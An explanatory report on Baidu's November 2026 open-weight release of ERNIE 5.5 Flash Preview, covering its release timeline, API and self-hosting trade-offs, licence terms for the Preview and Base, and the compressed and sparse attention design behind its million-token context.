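# Baidu's open-weight release of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview (November 2026)

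## The release and the background needed to follow it

On Tuesday 24 November 2026 the Chinese search company Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, a large language model for coding, office work and tasks that involve operating other software. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and the model's code can run the model on their own computers. The model has 280 billion weights, uses 14 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word), and can take in about a million tokens at once.

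Baidu released the weights on 24 November 2026, though some accounts give the date as the 25th. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 posted the news with download links at 14:27 Beijing time on the 24th, in *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that tracks downloadable models, listed the release the same day in *Baidu、280BのMoE言語モデル「ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview」公開* (2026). The wrong date probably comes from a later English report and from Baidu's own timetable. The report, TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026), appeared on the 25th, although its first sentence puts the release "on Tuesday", which was the 24th. Two weeks earlier, the business site 钛媒体 had announced the weights for 25 November in *百度文心5.5 Flash Preview发布，总参数2800亿，支持100万token上下文*. The technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) gave the same date as a deadline, which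 Baidu met, in *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌*.

### From base model to open Preview

Baidu released the model in stages. On 5 November it published the weights of an earlier stage, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes these weights as the checkpoint (a saved copy) from the end of pre-training, "before any mid- or post-training". They were intended for developers who wanted to do the remaining training themselves, for instance to fit the model to a particular profession or to compare training methods from a common starting point. They were of little use to someone who just wanted a working assistant. At that point, Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held only the base model, in two number formats.

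On Wednesday 11 November, Baidu opened access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview through Qianfan, its cloud platform. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) identifies it as the first post-trained version of the base. Customers could send the model requests but could not download it. Baidu promised to publish the weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. The next day the company presented the model again at its annual conference, and 新华网's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, lists it among the launches there. The model was already available before the conference, as 钛媒体 had reported it on Qianfan at 13:34 on 11 November.

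The weights followed on 24 November, 13 days after the API opened and 19 days after the base model. Developers could download them from Hugging Face and from ModelScope, a similar Chinese site.

Between 5 and 24 November, reports that Baidu had "open-sourced ERNIE 5.5 Flash" were true only of the base model. The test scores Baidu published on 5 November are also for the base model, while those it published on 11 November are for the Preview. The two models share an architecture but behave very differently because of how companies train such models.

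### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and in this way an answer grows from left to right. (ERNIE 5.5 Flash can also draft several tokens at a time and then check them, which speeds this up without changing the principle.)

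The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the question, any supplied documents and the answer. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview has a limit of 1,048,576 tokens (2^20), usually rounded to a million. 雷峰网 estimates that a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 Chinese characters, enough for several novels of ordinary length.

Few people type enough to fill the context window. Its size matters more for agents, which are models that work through a long job by calling other programs, reading the results and deciding on the next step. Baidu told 雷峰网 that the model worked for one to two hours on a typical demonstration video and made a median of about 170 tool calls. The results of such calls usually stay in the window and fill it up. A large window doesn't guarantee that the model can reliably find a detail in it, and only tests can show whether it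 does. Baidu pre-trained the base model on stretches of up to 128K tokens, about an eighth of the window's maximum.

The model uses its weights, or parameters, to compute those probabilities from the tokens so far. VentureBeat reasonably describes parameters as "the internal settings that govern a model's behavior", though training sets all 280 billion of them and hardly any has a meaning that a person could look up. Stored at two bytes each, they would fill 560 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer.

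Training starts with the model's weights set to more or less random numbers. In pre-training, the software feeds the model a passage of text, compares its prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Baidu repeated this process over 33.5 trillion tokens for ERNIE 5.5 Flash. A model has to learn a good deal of grammar, facts and programming to get better at this task, but the resulting base model still only continues text. When given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because questions often appear in lists in its training text.

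Post-training teaches such a model to follow instructions. The developer trains it further on examples of the wanted behaviour, or on tasks whose results software can score. TechNode reports that the Preview's post-training was aimed at coding, agent workflows and knowledge work. Baidu says the coding part used more than 14 million executable tasks, according to 雷峰网, and the company also trained the model specifically to use CAD programs and Blender, a 3D modelling program. Post-training is the only difference between Baidu's releases of 5 and 24 November.

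ERNIE 5.5 Flash has two parameter counts because it is a mixture of experts, a design in which parts of the network consist of many parallel subnetworks (the experts) and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 43 layers. In all but the first, a component called the router scores 512 experts and sends the token to ten of them, and one further expert processes every token. The router may send the next token to quite different experts. Each token uses 14 billion parameters, or 5% of the total, including the parts that all tokens share.

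For each token, the model does roughly as much arithmetic as one with 14 billion parameters. A model does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so some 28 billion operations here, against 560 billion if every parameter took part. Attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier ones, adds to this, and adds more as the text gets longer. But all 280 billion parameters have to be in memory that can be read quickly, because nobody knows in advance which experts the next token will need. 雷峰网 compares the parameters to stock in a warehouse, of which each token uses only a small part. Whether users have to provide that memory themselves depends on where the model runs.

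### Baidu's servers or one's own

From 11 to 24 November, the Preview could be used only through Baidu. Qianfan's API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send text over the internet to the model on Baidu's machines and receive an answer. Since 24 November, users can instead download the weights and run them with an inference engine, which is software that serves a model to its users. Baidu's release supports two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang.

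Cost is the easiest difference to quantify. An API customer buys no hardware and pays by the token. *文心全新开源模型发布，游戏开发、3D建模能力出色* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report reposted on 东方财富网, gives the launch prices per million tokens.

| | Busy hours | Quiet hours |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | 2 yuan | 1 yuan |
| Output, per million tokens | 8 yuan | 4 yuan |

Baidu charged half of this for a limited time. Filling the entire context window once costs about 2.1 yuan at the full busy-hour price and about half a yuan at the discounted quiet-hour price, but an agent that resends its whole history at each of 170 steps can run up a much larger bill. Someone who runs the downloaded weights pays Baidu nothing but has to buy or rent machines with enough memory for the whole model, and those cost the same whether they are busy or idle. The API will almost certainly be cheaper for occasional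 use, and running the weights oneself can save money only under a heavy, steady load.

People often want the weights more for control over their data than to save money. Everything a customer sends through the API goes to Baidu's servers, where its handling depends on Baidu's terms and the law that applies to Baidu. With downloaded weights, the text can stay on machines that the user controls. This matters for some of the work Baidu trained the model to do. 东方财富网 describes training environments for finance and law, with 300,000 simulated workspaces and 10 million reference files, and banks and law firms may not be free to send a client's papers to another company. Even with self-hosting, some data can leave the user's control. If the machines are rented, the data sits with the company that rents them out, and an agent that searches the web still sends its queries to outside services.

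Downloading the model also gives the user control over when it changes. A company that sells access can replace the model behind a name with a newer one, raise the price or end the service, and a customer whose product depends on the old behaviour has to adapt. A downloaded copy stays the same, and would keep working even if Baidu deleted the files from Hugging Face. Its faults also remain until the user downloads a better version or retrains the model. The user has to take on work that Baidu does for its API customers, such as keeping the service running and filtering harmful requests. Baidu advertises more than 200 tokens per second for each API user, but anyone running a downloaded copy has to achieve that speed themselves.

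Open weights also let other companies download the model, run it and sell access through their own APIs. Customers can then use the model without running it themselves or depending on Baidu, but they have to trust the new host to protect their data and to run the full model. 新华网 reported that Baidu's founder, Robin Li, complained at the November conference that resellers offer the same model at different prices and in uneven quality. Li had a commercial interest in saying so, because Baidu was launching a marketplace for model access that tests whether suppliers provide the model they advertise. But the complaint describes a real weakness of buying access from a third party, which customers can avoid by running the weights themselves.

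### "Flash", "Preview" and what may follow

ERNIE (文心, or Wenxin, in Chinese) is Baidu's family of language models, and 5.5 is the generation. According to 雷峰网, "Flash" is the industry's usual label for an efficiency tier, a line of models that balances ability against speed and cost instead of aiming for the highest possible ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek also uses the label for a model of nearly the same size. 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) compares Baidu's base model, which has 280 billion parameters with 14 billion active, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has 284 billion with 13 billion active. Baidu's model is very large by most people's standards but small next to the company's ERNIE 5.0, which has around 2.4 trillion parameters according to The Decoder, more than eight times as many.

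"Preview" marks a version that Baidu offers before it calls the model finished. Baidu also opened a preview of ERNIE 5.0 to the public and to Qianfan customers in November 2025, as eWeek's *Baidu Unveils ERNIE 5.0, New AI Chips* (2025) recounts. VentureBeat described a variant for text-heavy tasks at the time, ERNIE 5.0 Preview 1022. A later build, ERNIE-5.0-0110, appeared in a public ranking. This precedent suggests that the current Preview will have a successor too. The label applies only to the post-trained model, as Baidu released the base model without it.

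As far as news coverage shows, Baidu had neither released nor announced a final ERNIE 5.5 Flash or a larger ERNIE 5.5 by early December 2026. The word "Flash" suggests that a larger model exists or is on the way, but that is an inference from other companies' habits. The closest Baidu came to a statement was on 12 November, when Li, its founder, said the company would keep investing in a more advanced next generation of foundation models, without giving a name or date (可杨, 2026, *百度发布两款文心应用模型*). Baidu released two other models that day through the Qianfan API, one for fast "deep thinking" and one for facial micro-expressions. The first has the Chinese word for lightning in its name, which a translation program could easily render as "Flash", but Baidu presented both as application models, separate from ERNIE 5.5 Flash.

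## What was published and what the licences allow

Anyone can download two versions of ERNIE 5.5 Flash. The Preview is under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, and the Base is under a licence Baidu wrote itself.

### The files

| | Preview | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of training | After post-training | End of pre-training |
| Download sites | Hugging Face, ModelScope | Hugging Face |
| Number formats | BF16, FP8, FP4 | BF16, FP8 |
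| Licence | Apache 2.0 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License Agreement v1.0 |

BF16, FP8 and FP4 are number formats that use 16, 8 and 4 bits for each weight. Using fewer bits makes the files smaller and reduces the memory needed, but rounds the weights more coarsely. Developers usually start from BF16 if they want to train the model further, but can use a smaller copy if they only want to run it.

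Baidu keeps each format in a separate Hugging Face repository. Its collection has two repositories for the Base. One is marked BF16, and the other is presumably FP8, since ChinaTechNews's *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) gives those two formats. For the Preview, Local Model Watch links to a BF16 repository and also mentions FP8 and FP4. vLLM's *Ernie (Baidu)*, a page of launch recipes for the vLLM inference engine, has five entries under ERNIE-5.5-Flash: FP4, FP8 and BF16, then FP8 and BF16 again. That fits three copies of the Preview and two of the Base. The Base may also be on ModelScope, but 凤凰网's *百度发布最新模型文心5.5 Flash Base* (2026) mentions only Hugging Face, and Baidu's own page links to Hugging Face too.

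Hugging Face counts 286 billion parameters in each Base repository, while Baidu gives the figure as 280 billion. The two counts probably include different things, and the gap of about 2% makes no practical difference.

爱范儿 reports that Baidu supplied "supporting resources" with the Preview's weights but doesn't itemise them. They almost certainly include the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a configuration file with details such as the number of layers and experts, from which software can rebuild the network. An inference engine needs both to load a model. TechNode adds that the Preview and the Base share a tokenizer, so a developer can prepare training text once and use it with either.

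The weights are in safetensors, a file format that stores only numbers, so opening a file can't run hidden code on the user's machine. The code that runs the model comes with the inference engine. vLLM supports the model from version 0.32.0. Both vLLM and SGLang are open source, so outsiders can read exactly how the model gets from a prompt to an answer, but they can't see how Baidu produced the weights.

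### What Baidu kept back

Baidu released no training data with either model, and its Hugging Face collection contained no dataset. Baidu describes the pre-training text in outline, as a broad corpus with an emphasis on abilities "that are hard to add afterwards", such as working with whole code repositories. Outsiders therefore can't search the data for copyrighted books or for questions from the tests on which Baidu reports scores. Baidu also did not release the millions of practice tasks it used in post-training, which would be very valuable to other developers.

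The training code seems to be missing too. Baidu has described parts of its training system, and 凤凰网 mentions an improved version of Muon (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and FlashMask-4, a routine for computing attention. Even if developers can get such parts, they would still lack the program and settings that produced this model. Baidu released no checkpoints from the middle of training either, so researchers can compare the model before and after post-training but can't see what each step changed.

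Nor is there a larger ERNIE 5.5 to download.

A full technical report would fill some of these gaps. Baidu published one for the previous generation, *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang et al., 2026). For ERNIE 5.5 Flash, Local Model Watch links to three research papers and a release page about the Base, all published by Baidu. Each paper covers one component: drafting several tokens at once, mixing information within attention, or choosing experts. None of these documents is a report on the whole model, though Baidu may still publish one.

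There is no known safety evaluation of either model. Baidu's page for the Base has sections on architecture, pre-training, evaluation and getting started, but none on safety. The Preview's model card (the description that accompanies a model on Hugging Face) has a table of 20 tests. Local Model Watch reproduces 13 of them, all of which measure ability in coding, office work, tool use or reasoning. The other seven could include a safety test, but news reports on the release don't mention one.

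Baidu may well have tested the model privately. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required a security assessment from companies whose public AI services could influence public opinion. But there are no published figures for how often the Preview agrees to write malware or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Hidden instructions are a particular worry with agents, which read a lot of material from strangers and can act on it. The Base has not been trained to refuse anything. Further training can also remove refusals from the Preview, and Baidu can't recall copies already downloaded. Anyone who builds a service on these weights should plan to do their own safety testing.

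### Apache 2.0 and the Preview

The Preview is covered by version 2.0 of the Apache licence, which the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004. Users may run, change, copy and distribute the model, and charge money for any of this. The permission is worldwide, free of charge and irrevocable, so people who already have the Preview keep their rights even if Baidu releases the next model on stricter terms, as long as they meet the licence's conditions.

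Apache 2.0 also licenses any Baidu patents that the released model would otherwise infringe. Baidu's papers describe several new methods, and without this licence Baidu could sue users over any it has patented. A user who sues, claiming that the model infringes their own patent, loses the patent licence on the day they file. Baidu can't license patents that belong to other companies.

The conditions apply to people who pass the model on, changed or unchanged. They have to:

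- give each recipient a copy of the licence
- mark the files they have changed
- keep Baidu's copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices
- pass on the attributions in Baidu's NOTICE file, if the release has one

People who modify the model don't have to publish their changes. Apache 2.0 sets no cap on users or revenue and excludes no country or purpose, although ordinary law still applies. Users get no warranty and, except where the law says otherwise, can't hold Baidu liable for damage the model causes. The licence doesn't let them trade under Baidu's names, but they can make reasonable use of those names to say where the model came from.

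These rights come with the downloaded files, not with access through Qianfan.

### Baidu's own licence for the Base

Much less is clear about the Base. TechNode says only that it has "separate licensing terms". TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), an entry in a software directory, names the agreement and recommends reading it before any commercial use, but TrustList had not read it in full either. Would-be users therefore have to check the agreement itself to find out whether Baidu limits who may use the Base, for what purposes, at what scale or under what name.

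Other companies' licences show the kinds of restrictions to look for in Baidu's agreement. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models from 2024, prohibited certain uses and required companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Developers who distributed a model they had built from Llama had to start its name with "Llama". Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models excluded users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. These examples are not evidence about the terms of Baidu's agreement, which could be nearly as permissive as Apache 2.0.

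The choice is still odd, because Baidu used to release base models under Apache 2.0. TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025) reports that Baidu released ten models under that licence, along with supporting tools. One was a base model with 424 billion parameters, larger than the new one, and its model card, Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base-PT*, confirms that the licence permits commercial use. With ERNIE 5.5 Flash, Baidu put the standard permissive licence on the finished assistant and special terms on the base model. It may have done so because a base model is more useful to a rival building a competing assistant, but that is a guess.

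The special terms don't apply to users of the Preview. Although Baidu made the Preview from the Base, it presumably owns both and can license each as it likes. But a developer who began with the Base on 5 November did not gain Apache rights to it when the Preview came out on the 24th.

### A company that wants to sell a product

Suppose a small firm wants to sell contract-review software and plans to fine-tune ERNIE 5.5 Flash (train it a little further) on contracts that its lawyers have marked up.

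A firm that adapts the Preview to work with contracts can download the weights without Baidu's permission or a fee, and it can keep both its contracts and the resulting weights secret. Its other obligations depend on how it sells the product. If customers upload contracts to a website and the model stays on the firm's servers, the firm isn't passing the model on, so the conditions about notices don't apply and it doesn't have to tell customers that the model came from Baidu.

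Some law firms won't let contracts leave their premises and will want to run the model on their own machines. A company that supplies them with a fine-tuned version is distributing a modified copy, so it must include the Apache licence, keep Baidu's notices and mark the changed files. After full fine-tuning, that means every file of weights. The company can charge any price and forbid customers to resell its version. Calling the product "ERNIE Legal" would risk a trademark dispute, but the manual can say that it is "based on ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview".

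If the firm starts from the Base, it has to send the agreement to a lawyer first. The lawyer needs to check whether commercial use is free, whether it stays free if the product grows, and whether Baidu's terms also bind the firm's customers. The other questions are whether the firm can choose its own licence for the fine-tuned weights and whether Baidu can end the agreement. These questions might still apply if the firm sells through a website, because a company that writes its own licence can set terms for use as well as distribution. The firm also shouldn't assume that it has a patent licence.

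It would also have far more work to do, because it would have to train the Base to follow instructions before training it on contracts. The Preview is the better starting point for this product, both legally and technically. Because the two models share an architecture, a developer might also want to blend their weights, a common way to combine the strengths of related models. The developer would then have to comply with both licences.

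### "Open weights" and "open source"

ChinaTechNews wrote that Baidu had released the Base "under an open-source license". 凤凰网 used 开源 ("open source"), a term journalists in China apply to almost any downloadable model. Baidu is more careful on its English page, where it calls the Base "an open starting point for further training".

Both models are open-weight, which means only that anyone may download the weights. "Open source" is a stronger claim and can refer to the licence or to the whole model.

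The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, is the usual authority on open-source licences and keeps a list of those it approves. Under its definition, a licence can't exclude any group of people or field of work, so a cap on users or a list of forbidden uses would disqualify it. Apache 2.0 is on the list, but nothing in the coverage suggests that Baidu's agreement is, and ChinaTechNews had no evident basis for its description.

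The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of an open source AI system requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. By that standard, neither the Preview nor the Base is open source. Some developers find the definition too strict and call any model with Apache-licensed weights open source, while others find it too lax because it doesn't require the data itself. A few organisations do publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, for example, released its OLMo models with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

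This hardly matters to the contract firm, because Apache 2.0 gives it all the rights it needs. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know why the model gives a certain answer, or whether a test's questions were in its training data. The researcher can search OLMo's training text, but can only experiment on the finished weights of either ERNIE model.

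## How the model handles a million tokens

Ordinary attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones, could in principle handle a million tokens, but it would need so much memory and computation that the model would be far too expensive to run. Baidu therefore gives most layers of ERNIE 5.5 Flash a compressed record of the distant text and lets only a few layers look up individual tokens in that text.

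### Ordinary attention and what it costs

ERNIE 5.5 Flash represents each token as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers that every layer updates in turn. An ordinary attention layer computes three more vectors from it, called the query, key and value. The query works like a search term, the key like an index entry, and the value like the content filed under that entry.

To process a new token, the layer compares the new token's query with the key of every token so far. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products to get a score for each one. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then uses these weights to average the tokens' values, and the result is the information added to the new token from the text. Each layer of ERNIE 5.5 Flash runs 64 of these searches, called heads, in parallel, each with different learned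 queries, keys and values.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the inference engine computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Each token adds an entry in every layer, so doubling the length of the text doubles the size of the cache. *Virtual Head Attention* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the three Baidu papers linked to the release, gives the size as 4Hd bytes per token per layer in the BF16 format. H is the number of heads that have their own keys and values, and d is the length of each vector. The 4 comes from storing a key and a value for each head, at two bytes per number. With eight such heads and vectors of 128 numbers, each token takes up 4 kilobytes in each layer.

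Computation grows faster than memory as a text gets longer. Each token is compared with itself and every token before it, so reading a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons per head in each layer. That comes to 8.6 billion comparisons for a text of 131,072 tokens (128K) and 550 billion for one of 1,048,576, which is 8 times as long and needs 64 times as many.

For years, developers have reduced the resources this takes by limiting some layers to part of the text. Zhang, in an online history of the technique, credits the French company Mistral with bringing the sliding window to open models. Attention in those models covered only the latest 4,096 tokens. Google's Gemma 2 then alternated between layers that used a window and layers that used the full text. In DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention, each layer combined summaries of blocks of text, a few selected blocks in full, and a window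 of recent tokens. ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses much the same methods but divides them between different layers.

### One token's path through 43 layers

According to 智东西, 37 of the model's 43 layers use Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) and six use Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA). Baidu says only that one layer in seven uses MLA, which is roughly consistent with those counts. The exact layout is in the model's configuration file.

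Suppose an agent has nearly filled the context window with a company's source code and the results of its tool calls. It now needs to write a call to a function defined 900,000 tokens earlier and get the name exactly right.

An HCA layer merges every 128 past tokens into a single cache entry. A million tokens become 8,192 entries, and the layer compares the new token's query with all of them. In English, 128 tokens are roughly 90 to 100 words, so each entry is something like a summary of a paragraph, stored as numbers, with contents determined by training. The layer also keeps a short window of recent tokens uncompressed, which covers the code the agent has just written. The model can use this layer to locate the relevant part of the program near the beginning, but it probably can't recover the function's exact name from it, because the name shares an entry with more than a hundred other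 tokens.

An MLA layer keeps an entry for every token but saves memory by storing each entry as one compressed vector, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values of all its heads. Running attention over a million of these entries would still be slow, so Baidu added DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). A lightweight component called the indexer quickly scores every past position, and full attention runs only on the k highest-scoring positions. If the function's definition is among them, the model can copy the name from it.

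Once an MLA layer fetches the name, the name becomes part of the new token's vector, and all later layers can use it, including the HCA layers. This is why a few MLA layers may be enough. But the model has only six chances to look up a detail. If the indexer misses the right position every time, the model has to rely on the compressed traces.

Baidu gives no value for k in its description. DeepSeek used 2,048 in DeepSeek-V3.2, an earlier model built on the same method. With that setting, an MLA layer in ERNIE would run full attention on 0.2% of the tokens in a million-token window.

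Baidu says that the computation for "core attention" for each query "stays constant as the context grows". This is true of the full attention computation in the MLA layers, but the indexer still has to score every past position. Its total work on a text therefore grows with the square of the length, as in ordinary attention. The work of the HCA layers also grows this way, at 1/128 of the rate. If each MLA layer has its own indexer and k is 2,048, the six indexers make about 3.3 trillion comparisons while reading a full window. HCA and MLA attention together make about 0.17 trillion per head. Each indexer comparison takes much less computation, but the indexers make so many at this length that they could well account for a noticeable part of the total.

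Baidu reports that with DSA the MLA layers matched the pre-training loss of ordinary attention and trained "substantially faster". The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over all tokens. Most tokens are fairly easy to predict from the last few paragraphs, so an indexer that sometimes missed a crucial detail half a million tokens back would barely affect that average. Tests of retrieval from long texts are better evidence of whether the indexer finds such details.

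### Counting the cache entries

The table shows how many entries a full window of 1,048,576 tokens needs with the layout that 智东西 reports.

| | Layers | Entries per layer | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA | 37 | 8,192 | 303,104 |
| MLA | 6 | 1,048,576 | 6,291,456 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash, all layers | 43 | | 6,594,560 |
| If every layer kept every token | 43 | 1,048,576 | 45,088,768 |

The model needs about 6.6 million entries instead of 45.1 million, or 15% as many. The six MLA layers account for 95% of the 6.6 million, so compressing the other 37 layers further would save almost nothing. The count excludes the HCA layers' short windows of recent tokens and any keys that the indexer stores.

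These are counts of entries, not bytes. An entry in an HCA layer, an entry in an MLA layer and a full set of ordinary keys and values can differ in size, so the memory saving may be larger or smaller than the saving in entries. The cache's size in gigabytes also depends on the number format the engine uses to store it.

GLM-5.3-Flash, a rival model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has a less extreme split. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* counts 34 layers of linear attention and 11 that combine MLA with DSA. A linear attention layer updates a record of fixed size with each token, so its memory use doesn't grow with the text. GLM's cache grows by 11 entries per token, while ERNIE's grows by about 6.3. ERNIE has fewer layers with exact access than GLM, but its remaining layers keep a record that grows with the text, whereas GLM's linear layers have to fit the whole text into a record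 of fixed size.

### How Baidu spent its memory budget

HCA takes up so little memory that the main design question was how to use the rest of the cache. One option was Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), which merges every four tokens into one entry and attends only to a selection of the entries. DeepSeek paired CSA with HCA in its V4 models. If entries are equal in size, six MLA layers take up as much cache as 24 CSA layers. Baidu could therefore have given more than half of the model's layers access to a slightly less detailed version of the distant text, but it chose to give six layers access to an entry for every token.

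Baidu says it compared the two options in pre-training, at a similar cache size, and that HCA with MLA did better. It doesn't give the margin or the size of the models it compared. The result is plausible, because merging even four tokens can blur details an agent has to copy exactly, such as file names and figures. But DeepSeek presumably had reasons for its choice too, and Baidu's account doesn't show whether the result would hold for other training data.

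The layers also differ in the width of their heads, meaning the length of the vectors that each head compares. Wider heads can represent finer distinctions, but each comparison takes more computation. MLA layers work with individual tokens, so Baidu limited their heads to 256 numbers. It made the HCA heads twice as wide, at 512 numbers, because HCA layers make so few comparisons that the extra width adds little computation. At the end of a full window, a new token in an HCA layer is compared with 8,192 compressed entries and a few recent tokens.

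### The gate

Both types of layer also have a gate, a set of learned multipliers that can turn the attention output up or down. Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head has to take information from somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. The gate can reduce that head's output to almost nothing. Baidu says earlier work had shown that gates improve quality and make training more stable.

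The gate for each token is usually computed from the token's full vector of 4,096 numbers. Baidu instead computes it from the query latent, a compressed version of the query that the layer has to compute anyway. The latent has 1,024 numbers, so each number in the gate takes a quarter as many weights to compute. Baidu reports that this gate also gave better results in its ablations, experiments that change one part of a model at a time, but doesn't give the scores.

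### Mixing the heads

In an ordinary attention layer, the heads work separately until the layer combines their outputs. Baidu added a small step that lets them share information before then. The step comes from Ding and colleagues' Virtual Head Attention (VHA), although ERNIE 5.5 Flash appears to use only half of that method.

Ding and colleagues started from grouped-query attention (GQA), a common way to shrink the cache. Each head has its own query, but several heads share one set of keys and values. Heads with shared keys tend to find similar things, which is a drawback. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, reducing eight sets of keys and values to two lowered the average score on eight tests by 1.00 point. Halving the number of query heads as well lowered the average by another 0.71 points.

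VHA keeps this slimmed-down layout and makes up for the loss with two extra steps during training. Premix comes before attention. It multiplies each query by a different learned matrix for each set of keys and values, so that 8 queries and 2 sets yield 16 distinct "virtual" heads. Postmix comes after attention and is the step that matches Baidu's description of ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Its formula is

Y′ = (I + BAᵀ)Y

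Y is a table of numbers with one row for each head's output. A and B are learned matrices with one row per head and only a few columns. Multiplying Y by Aᵀ combines the heads' outputs into a few blends, and multiplying by B adds some of each blend back to every head. The identity matrix, I, passes the original outputs through unchanged. B starts as all zeros, so the step has no effect at first and the mixing develops gradually during training. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, A and B each had 16 rows and 4 columns, so the step added only 128 numbers per layer.

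Postmix doesn't enable the research models to compute anything new. The layer next multiplies the outputs by a much larger learned matrix, and Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of that matrix would have the same effect as Postmix. After training, they merge the two, which removes the extra step. They attribute the benefit to training, since splitting one matrix into several changes how each adjustment affects the whole.

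Baidu says the mixing in ERNIE 5.5 Flash runs inside the attention routine with "negligible overhead", so it apparently remains a separate operation. The gate may be why it stays separate. If the gate comes after the mixing, the mixing can't be merged into the next matrix, because the gate's values differ from token to token.

The experiments with Postmix alone are the most relevant to ERNIE, because Baidu kept only that half of the method. At 1.7 billion parameters, the slimmed-down layout scored 52.38 with neither step, 53.95 with Postmix alone and 54.50 with both. Ordinary GQA, with a cache four times as large, scored 54.09. At 4 billion parameters, Postmix alone scored 57.22 and ordinary GQA 56.90. Postmix therefore seems to help even without the other step, at least in small models.

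The full method's results are less consistent. Ding and colleagues trained models at four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each, and VHA beat GQA by 0.05 to 0.81 points. The smallest of these leads could easily be chance, since the GQA version of the smallest model had averages ranging from 49.79 to 50.39 across three training runs. The lead was clearer in a 30-billion-parameter model with an ERNIE-style design, trained on 500 billion tokens, where VHA averaged 50.36, MLA 49.66 and GQA 47.76. This comparison applies only loosely to ERNIE 5.5 Flash, because the paper treats MLA as a competitor to VHA, while Baidu's model combines MLA with part of VHA.

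### Virtual Head Attention on long texts

To test performance on long texts, Ding and colleagues trained another pair of models, one using VHA and the other GQA. Each had 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. They tested both on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding facts planted in a long text.

| Text length | VHA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| 8K tokens | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| 16K | 88.5 | 78.2 |
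| 32K | 85.3 | 72.6 |
| 64K | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| 128K | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Average | 84.4 | 73.0 |

About half of the 11.4-point difference comes from a single task, variable tracking. The text contains a chain of assignments (X1 is 12345, X2 equals X1, and so on), and the model has to list all the variables with the same value. On texts of 128K tokens, VHA scored 83.0 and GQA scored 3.0. Something probably went wrong in that particular GQA run, because the model's score on texts of 32K tokens fell from 49.4 before the last stage of training to 3.2 afterwards. Without variable tracking, VHA's average lead is about 6 points, which is still substantial.

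Other tests gave mixed results. At the end of training, VHA led GQA by 38.2 to 31.1 on BABILong, which hides the facts needed for simple reasoning inside long books, and the two were level on InfiniteBench. VHA also led on LongBench-v2, by 24.2 to 18.9, but neither model beat random guessing, which would score about 25 because each question has four possible answers. GQA was ahead on tasks where the model has to learn from examples in its prompt.

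These figures are scores for research models, not for ERNIE 5.5 Flash. The research models used all of VHA, including Premix, and had a different attention layout, with one full-attention layer for every three sliding-window layers. They had no HCA, MLA or indexer. The results support Baidu's decision to mix the heads, but they are not evidence that ERNIE 5.5 Flash can find a detail in a million tokens.

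A model's performance can fall even within the length it was trained on. The VHA model lost 13 points on RULER between 8K and 128K tokens, although its last stage of training used texts of 128K tokens.

### From 128K to a million tokens

Baidu says the model "supports" a million tokens for fine-tuning and inference, although its pre-training stopped at 128K.

One difficulty is representing how far apart tokens are, because attention compares them without regard to their order. Most current models rotate the query and key vectors by angles that depend on the token's position. Distances that never occurred in training produce unfamiliar combinations of angles, and the model's answers can get much worse. Developers usually slow the rotation and train the model a little more on longer texts. Ding and colleagues did this twice, raising the number that sets the slowest rotations from 10,000 to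 640,000 for texts of 32K and to 5 million for 128K. Baidu may have included longer texts in the post-training that turned the Base into the Preview, but the published 128K figure applies only to pre-training.

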